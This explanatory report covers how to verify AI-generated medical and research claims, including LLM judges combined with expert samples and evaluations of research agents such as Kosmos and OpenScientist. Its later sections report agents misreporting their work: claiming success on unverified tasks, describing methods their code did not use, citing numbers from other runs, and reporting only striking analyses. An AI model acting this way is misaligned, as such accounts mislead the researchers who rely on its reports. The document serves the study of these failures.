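Farrow and colleagues then tested 380 pairs with tied scores using a different method, which split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. It flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the altered answers. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were correct. Experts would have to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

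Omissions are harder to screen for. In DeLucia's study, the language models used as judges (Llama 3.3, OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini) saved almost no work, because clinicians would have had to read more than 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Newer models may do better, but until a team has shown that its own judge does, giving the judge a list of required facts, as MedFactEval did, is safer.

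### Correcting cheap verdicts with an expert sample

A team can also use an imperfect model judge to estimate an error rate if experts check a random sample of the same claims. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces the general method, which gives valid confidence intervals even if the model's predictions are inaccurate.

Let Y be the expert's verdict on a claim and J the judge's, with 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "right". For any set of claims:

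mean of Y = mean of J + mean of (Y − J)

The team knows the judge's verdict on every claim, so it can calculate the mean of J exactly. It knows the difference Y − J only for the claims that experts have checked, but a random sample gives a fair estimate of its mean. Therefore:

estimated error rate = mean of J over all claims + mean of (Y − J) over the expert sample

Suppose the judge marks 8% of 20,000 claims wrong, and experts check 400 of them.

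| | Expert says "wrong" | Expert says "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says "wrong" | 33 | 3 |
| Judge says "right" | 9 | 355 |

The experts found nine errors that the judge missed and rejected three of its flags. The mean difference is (9 − 3) ÷ 400, or 1.5 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's rate of 8% gives an estimated error rate of 9.5%.

The experts' verdicts alone would give 42 ÷ 400 = 10.5%. The combined estimate is lower because the judge marked 9% of the sample wrong but only 8% of all the claims, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more errors than usual.

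The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the experts differ. The variance of the estimate has two main parts:

variance ≈ variance of J ÷ number of judged claims + variance of (Y − J) ÷ number of expert-checked claims

With many judged claims, the first part is close to zero. For the second part, Y − J is 0 when the verdicts match, 1 when the judge misses an error and −1 when it raises a false alarm. Its square is 1 whenever the verdicts differ, so the mean of the squares is the share of claims on which they differ, d. Subtracting the square of the mean difference, b, gives the variance:

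variance of (Y − J) = d − b²

If the judge's misses and false alarms roughly balance, b is close to zero and the variance is about d. Without a judge, the variance of a single expert verdict is p × (1 − p), where p is the error rate, so an error rate of 10% gives 0.09. A judge that differs from the experts on 3% of claims reduces this to 0.03, which narrows the margin of error as much as tripling the expert hours would. A judge that differs on 8% reduces it only to 0.08.

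Results improve if the team multiplies J by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the estimate, so that a poor judge counts for less. With a weight of 0, only the experts' verdicts count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, and that with a well-chosen weight it is never less precise than an estimate from the experts alone. The best weight is the covariance of Y and J divided by the variance of J.

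The table assumes 400 expert-checked claims, an error rate of 10%, no net bias and a very large number of judged claims. "Value" is the number of hours experts would need to reach the same precision without a judge, divided by the hours they actually spend.

| Share of claims on which judge and experts differ | Margin, full weight | Value | Margin, best weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | ±2.9 points | 1.0 | ±2.9 points | 1.0 |
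| 10% | ±3.1 | 0.9 | ±2.6 | 1.2 |
| 8% | ±2.8 | 1.1 | ±2.4 | 1.4 |
| 5% | ±2.2 | 1.8 | ±2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3% | ±1.7 | 3.0 | ±1.6 | 3.3 |

A judge that agrees with experts on 92% of claims therefore barely narrows the margin at full weight. This is less surprising given that a program that approved every claim would agree with them on 90%.

It is hard for a judge to differ from experts on only 3% of claims. *JHealthBench-L* graded the same answers on the same criteria twice, and 7.3% of the judge's verdicts changed. When two runs disagree, at least one must differ from the expert, so such a judge differs from experts on at least 3.65% of items on average. Experts also disagree with each other. In Vladika's review of cancer answers, any two physicians differed on about 8% of the facts, so no judge could come within 3% of both. A team is more likely to reach 3% if its expert verdicts have been adjudicated.

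The judge in the screening example misses 42 errors and raises 169 false alarms, so it is wrong on 10.5% of the 2,000 claims. At full weight, it would make the estimate less precise than using no judge. At the best weight, about 0.46, it would make the estimate as precise as nearly 1.5 times the expert hours would without a judge.

### Conditions for using the correction

The expert sample must be random, or the team must reweight it. If experts check only the claims that the judge flagged, they will see its false alarms but none of its misses. The judge must also have checked many more claims than the experts. If the judge disagrees with the experts on 3% of claims, the margin of error is ±1.7 points when the judge has checked 20,000 claims and ±2.0 points when it has checked only 2,000.

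As in any first-pass review, experts should give their verdicts before seeing the judge's. Otherwise, the two will seem to agree more than they do. For the same reason, a team that uses expert verdicts to improve the judge's instructions needs a new sample for the correction.

A biased judge does not bias the estimate, because the expert sample measures the bias and removes it. The full formula for the variance is d − b², where b is the judge's net bias. Only the shortcut of using d alone assumes that the net bias is small. When it is large, d overstates the variance.

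The judge's mistakes may also cluster within answers. If so, the team should calculate the margin from differences between whole answers, as it would for expert verdicts alone. For planning, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software that calculates sample sizes.

The method adjusts the judge's results towards the experts' judgments, so if the experts miss errors, the estimated error rate will still tend to be too low. Using the judge will also make that estimate look more precise. The review therefore still needs planted errors.

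### When to validate the judge again

A judge needs retesting whenever its model, instructions or searchable sources change. If the team has kept the old claims and their expert verdicts, it can run the new judge on them and count how often the judge's verdicts differ from the experts', without using any more expert time. The team should keep these claims private to avoid contamination.

A change in the answering model takes more work, because experts have to check a fresh random sample of the new model's claims. The old claims come from the old model, and the new one may make errors that are more convincing or that the judge is more likely to make too. Experts also have to check a fresh sample when the topics or the method of splitting answers changes.

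A larger fresh sample gives the team a better chance of noticing that a judge has begun to differ from experts more often. Suppose the judge used to differ from them on 3% of claims. If that rate hasn't changed, eight or more differences in 100 new claims would occur only about 1% of the time, so eight is a reasonable alarm level. But if the rate has risen to 8%, a sample of 100 will trigger that alarm only slightly more than half the time. With 200 claims and an alarm at 12 differences, the chance of noticing the rise is nearly 90%, and the chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed is about 2%. At six minutes per claim, checking 200 claims takes 20 hours.

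A team should also rerun the judge on the stored claims on a fixed schedule, for example before each new batch of answers, to catch unannounced updates to the judge's model. If the team estimates every error rate with prediction-powered inference and a new expert sample, that sample also shows how often the judge and the experts now differ, so the more expensive test adds no cost.

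## Can claim-level review show that a new research finding is right?

Claim-level review can expose a false step in a new finding, but it can't show on its own that the finding is right. In the reviews described so far, reviewers compared claims with existing sources such as a guideline, a trial report or a Cochrane review. When an AI system analyses new data or proposes a new hypothesis, no published text contains the answer. To check a claim that two substances rise and fall together in mouse brains, a reviewer may have to load the measurements and repeat the analysis.

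Developers call systems that do this work research agents or AI scientists. These systems write and run code, search the literature and report their findings, often working for hours without human help.

### The Kosmos evaluation

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent of the same name from Edison Scientific, a commercial spinout of FutureHouse. A scientist gives the agent a dataset and an objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. The output has three or four narratives of about 25 claims each, and every claim links to code or a paper.

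To measure accuracy, the researchers asked expert scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three reports "supported" or "refuted". The scientists had the report and the dataset but not the code or papers behind the statements. Their task depended on the type of statement. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the confidence intervals treat the statements as independent.

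| Type of statement | What the scientist did | Judged accurate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the dataset afresh | 85.5% (47 of 55) | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | Searched for supporting papers | 82.1% (23 of 28) | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | Judged whether the statement followed from the reported results | 57.9% (11 of 19) | 36% to 77% |
| All | | 79.4% (81 of 102) | 71% to 86% |

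The scientists were not given the code, so they had to reproduce the analyses independently. In one case, Kosmos had reported a very strong negative correlation between a type of membrane fat and carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. The scientist found only a weak correlation (p of about 0.3) and suspected that Kosmos had mixed up values from different mice. A reviewer who compared the statement with Kosmos's own output might well have approved it.

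Some of the rules were lenient. A literature statement could pass if the evidence supported part of it and was inconclusive about the rest. The scientist could at first answer "Unsure", but if the reason was that a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. Some verdicts therefore apply to a clarified version of what Kosmos wrote.

Scientists were told to assume, when reviewing synthesis statements, that the surrounding results were correct, so the 57.9% is the share of inferences that were reasonable if those results were right. If each inference rested on one data-analysis result with an independent 85.5% chance of being right, only about half of the synthesis statements (0.855 × 0.579 = 49.5%) would have both a correct basis and a sound inference.

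The effective sample is also smaller than 102 statements, because they came from only three reports. With 34 statements per report, an intracluster correlation of 0.05 would reduce the effective sample to about 38. Mitchener and colleagues call the reports representative, but their Methods section gives no rule for choosing them. The example instructions concern one of the seven discoveries the paper showcases, so ordinary runs could be less accurate.

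Edison staff led the evaluation and coordinated the experts. The abstract describes the evaluators as independent scientists, but the contributions list credits ten co-authors, including an Edison supervisor, with evaluating Kosmos's output. The list does not show whether any of them judged these 102 statements.

Rodriques and Hinks (2025) write in the company's announcement of Kosmos that 79.4% of its "conclusions" are accurate. That figure is for the statements evaluated, more than half of which were results of data analysis. Synthesis statements, which are closer to what most readers would call conclusions, were accurate 57.9% of the time. The announcement also warns that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, which a verdict of "supported" does not record.

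### Testing Kosmos against random genes

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently tested three Kosmos hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They tested whether the genes Kosmos had chosen did better than genes picked at random. This null comparison shows how impressive a result would look by chance alone. The table has four rows because one hypothesis concerned two genes.

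| What Kosmos proposed | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict the response of p53, a protein that stops cells with damaged DNA from dividing or triggers their death | Rank correlation of −0.40 in four cell lines | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 breast cancer cell lines | 34.1% |
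| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | Correlation of 0.70 in the same 16 lines | 0.39% |
| A 12-gene score predicts recurrence after radiotherapy and hormone treatment for prostate cancer | Concordance index of 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.7% |

Nusrat and Nusrat conclude that the CDO1 finding was well supported, the 12-gene score was uncertain and the p53 hypothesis was false.

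A reviewer who checked each statement about the prostate score separately could miss how the score compares with random ones. Its hazard ratio was 2.46 (P = 0.007), and rerunning the analysis would confirm both numbers, but 37% of random 12-gene scores had an effect at least as large. Few random scores matched its concordance index, which measures how well a score ranks patients by time to recurrence. The hazard ratio comparison is rougher, because a hazard ratio also depends on how widely each score varies between patients. The prostate score probably contains some information, but many other sets of genes might predict recurrence too, for example by tracking how fast tumour cells divide.

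The test used too few cell lines to show that the p53 hypothesis is false. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match, in either direction, would occur by chance 2 times in 24, or 8% of the time. Because the data could not have given the hypothesis convincing support, "not supported" is a fairer verdict than "false".

The CDO1 result is also less secure than it seems, because Nusrat and Nusrat tested it on the same data that Kosmos had analysed. 0.39% of 10,000 genes is 39 genes. If Kosmos searched thousands of genes for a strong correlation, it was almost certain to find one like this. Data from other cell lines could show whether the correlation is real.

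### Expert review of OpenScientist

Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *OpenScientist*, had experts examine four case studies by an open-source research agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several of the researchers had also worked on the Kosmos paper. The team selected the cases to demonstrate what the agent can do, so the results don't give an error rate, but they show which checks catch which errors.

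In the first case, the agent analysed blood tests from 325 people to find the best marker of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. It chose the same marker as a separate human-led analysis, and every reported result matched the script that produced it. But the researchers ran the case ten times while refining their instructions, and some runs contained serious errors. In one, the agent read empty cells as zeros, so it counted people without a brain scan result as free of amyloid. It also treated duplicate records as separate people and applied results from a subset to the whole cohort. Comparing a report with its script would not reveal such errors, because both would contain them.

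In another case, the agent studied gene activity in neurons affected by Alzheimer's disease. An expert recalculated the changes and got almost the same numbers (r = 0.983). But the agent included a gene in its proposed mechanism because the change in its activity was statistically significant, even though it was only about 1%. The analysis also did not account for the cells coming from only eight donors, an omission that can make trivial differences look significant.

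In a third case, the agent built a model to predict survival from blood proteins and tested it on data from people not used to build it. The model's concordance index was 0.796, compared with 0.615 for age and sex alone. Reviewers still found some of the agent's biological explanations overconfident, so successful prediction did not make the explanations reliable.

The most revealing case concerned multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The agent formed four hypotheses from one dataset and tested them on two others. The researchers had secretly scrambled the disease stages in one of these two, which removed any real link between stage and gene activity. The agent found support for three hypotheses in the real data and, according to the Results section, for none of those three in the scrambled data. According to the Discussion, however, some hypotheses remained statistically supported after scrambling.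 The agent also reported 582 significant differences in gene activity in the scrambled data, where a sound correction for multiple tests should usually leave none.

The scrambled data also weaken a result that Roberts and colleagues call a genuine biological insight. The agent rejected its fourth hypothesis because the largest change in gene activity came at an earlier stage than it had predicted. The researchers treat the appearance of this pattern in both datasets as replication. But a pattern that survives scrambling may have nothing to do with disease stage. It could come from group sizes, for example, because differences are easier to detect in larger groups.

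### Why correct claims can lead to a wrong conclusion

An agent can reach a false conclusion by running many analyses and reporting only the most striking results. Kosmos carries out an average of 166 data analyses per run. If each tested for one effect that did not exist, at the usual 5% threshold, about eight would look significant by chance. A report built on those eight could pass every claim check, because repeating them on the same data would give the same results. To recognise the problem, reviewers would need to know about the other 158 analyses.

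A conclusion can also cover the wrong population, as with the advice that "all patients" should take colchicine. Even within one dataset, the definition of the population can determine the result. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that found no significant improvement in bone cancer survival since the 1990s. When an AI agent used a different definition of bone cancer, which added 3,974 records, the improvement became significant. An expert judged the new definition less defensible than the original. That judgment required knowledge of the disease and the database.

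Finally, the inference can be faulty. In the Kosmos study, a type of unsaturated fat made up 31.0% of one class of brain fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Untreated mice had 30.6% and did not differ significantly from either group. Kosmos inferred that the brain was adapting its membranes to the cold. The scientist reviewing this statement took the numbers as correct but rejected the inference, because the change was small and the untreated mice fell in between.

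Small error rates also add up when a conclusion depends on several claims. If it needs six independent claims that are each 85% likely to be right, the chance that all six are right is:

0.85⁶ = 0.38

For a 90% chance that all six claims are right, each would have to be 98.3% likely to be right. If each is 85% likely to be right and errors tend to occur together, the chance that all six are right is higher than 38% but can't exceed 85%. The structure of the argument matters more. If any one of three independent lines of evidence is enough for the conclusion, and each is 85% likely to be right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.15³, or 99.7%.

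Reviewers should therefore work backwards from the conclusion and check every claim it depends on, because a random sample could easily miss one.

### Reproduction as verification

Agents can now repeat some published analyses on their own. Liu and colleagues gave an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol the data and documentation for 20 published studies based on a US cancer registry. The agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims, where a number counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published figure.

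A failed reproduction doesn't show that the original claim was false. Of the 420 claims that the agent could not reproduce, about 60% failed because of data problems, mostly missing data, and 11% because the agent made a mistake. In another 11%, the original paper and its documentation did not fully specify the analysis. Agents' performance also varies by field. In *PAPERBENCHX*, by Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), the best of ten agent set-ups fully reproduced only 14% of 93 tasks from 12 research areas.

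A successful reproduction is also limited because it repeats the original researchers' choices, so Liu's team had agents try other defensible ways of analysing the data. These alternatives changed or seriously weakened 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings, according to a language model's assessment. A co-author with medical expertise examined ten of the flagged cases in depth. Nine did not show that a defensible alternative would change the conclusion, and one needed further review.

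Liu and colleagues see this as an encouraging sign for the published studies. That is reasonable for the alternatives they tried, but the expert did not look for problems that the agents had missed. Of the 55 findings, 41 were each flagged by only one of the six agent set-ups. The researchers suggest that the set-ups complement each other, but the expert's verdicts make it likely that many of these flags were false alarms.

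In the case that needed further review, a study made a common error of inference. It attributed the rise in a rare head and neck cancer mainly to nasal cavity tumours, based on separate significance tests for nasal and other tumours. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the two trends (p = 0.46). This suggests that the study may have overstated the contrast, though it doesn't prove that the trends were equal.

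### What other checks cost and settle

Mitchener and colleagues assume that a data analysis takes an expert two hours. The other costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Check | Cost | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the agent's code | Minutes, plus computing | Whether the code gives the reported number | Whether it is the right analysis |
| Repeat the analysis from the data | About two hours | Whether another analyst gets the same result | Whether the result holds in other data |
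| Compare with a random baseline | A few hours | Whether the result stands out from chance | Whether the agent searched until it found something |
| Check the inference as a separate claim | 15 to 30 minutes | Whether the conclusion follows from the results | Whether the results are right |
| Test the finding in new data | Days to months | Whether the pattern appears elsewhere | What causes it |
| Run a laboratory experiment | Weeks to years | Whether the effect occurs in cells or animals | Whether patients benefit |
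| Run a clinical trial | Years | Whether a treatment helps the patients studied | Whether it helps other patients |

Reviewers should run the code themselves, because an agent's account of its success is poor evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none had been verified. Reviewers should also read the code. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, audited 75 AI-written computing papers and found that several agents often described sophisticated methods when their code followed a simple rule.

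A number can also be real but belong to a different analysis. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims in papers by research agents in physics, chemistry and related fields. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from another experiment, measure or run. A reviewer who only searched the files for each number would have approved at least 87% of these errors, so reviewers have to confirm which analysis produced each number.

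A reviewer must find an inference before checking it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, a 2026 test on weather research, told AI tools to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. A claim-level review could use similar labels. The reviewer would then see the results that an inference depends on and decide whether it follows from them, for the same patients and with the same degree of certainty.

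Changing the conditions is another way to test an explanation. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied 28 attempts by coding agents to tell two kinds of particle apart in a physics simulation. In seven, the result held up when rerun, but the agent's explanation contradicted its own data or was broader than the data supported. Testing the explanations under slightly different conditions exposed the ones that were too broad. A medical reviewer could similarly check whether an effect found in one hospital or age group appears in another.

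Laboratory tests provide evidence that rereading the report cannot. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that researchers working with Google's Co-Scientist found new drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia and confirmed their effects in vitro (outside the body). Clinical trials are needed to show whether the drugs help patients, and even these can conflict, as the two large colchicine trials did.

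Generating findings costs far less than checking them. A Kosmos run cost $200 at launch, and a typical OpenScientist run costs less than $10. If a 25-claim Kosmos narrative has the same mix of claims as the evaluation sample, 13 or 14 are data analyses, and repeating them would take about 27 hours of expert time. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents could produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them, and proposes a reporting standard that puts more emphasis on trying to prove findings wrong.

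Reviewers can save much of this time by checking the main inference first. In the Kosmos evaluation, synthesis statements failed most often, and judging them required no new analysis. After that check, reviewers can spend hours repeating the analyses only if the conclusion would follow from them.
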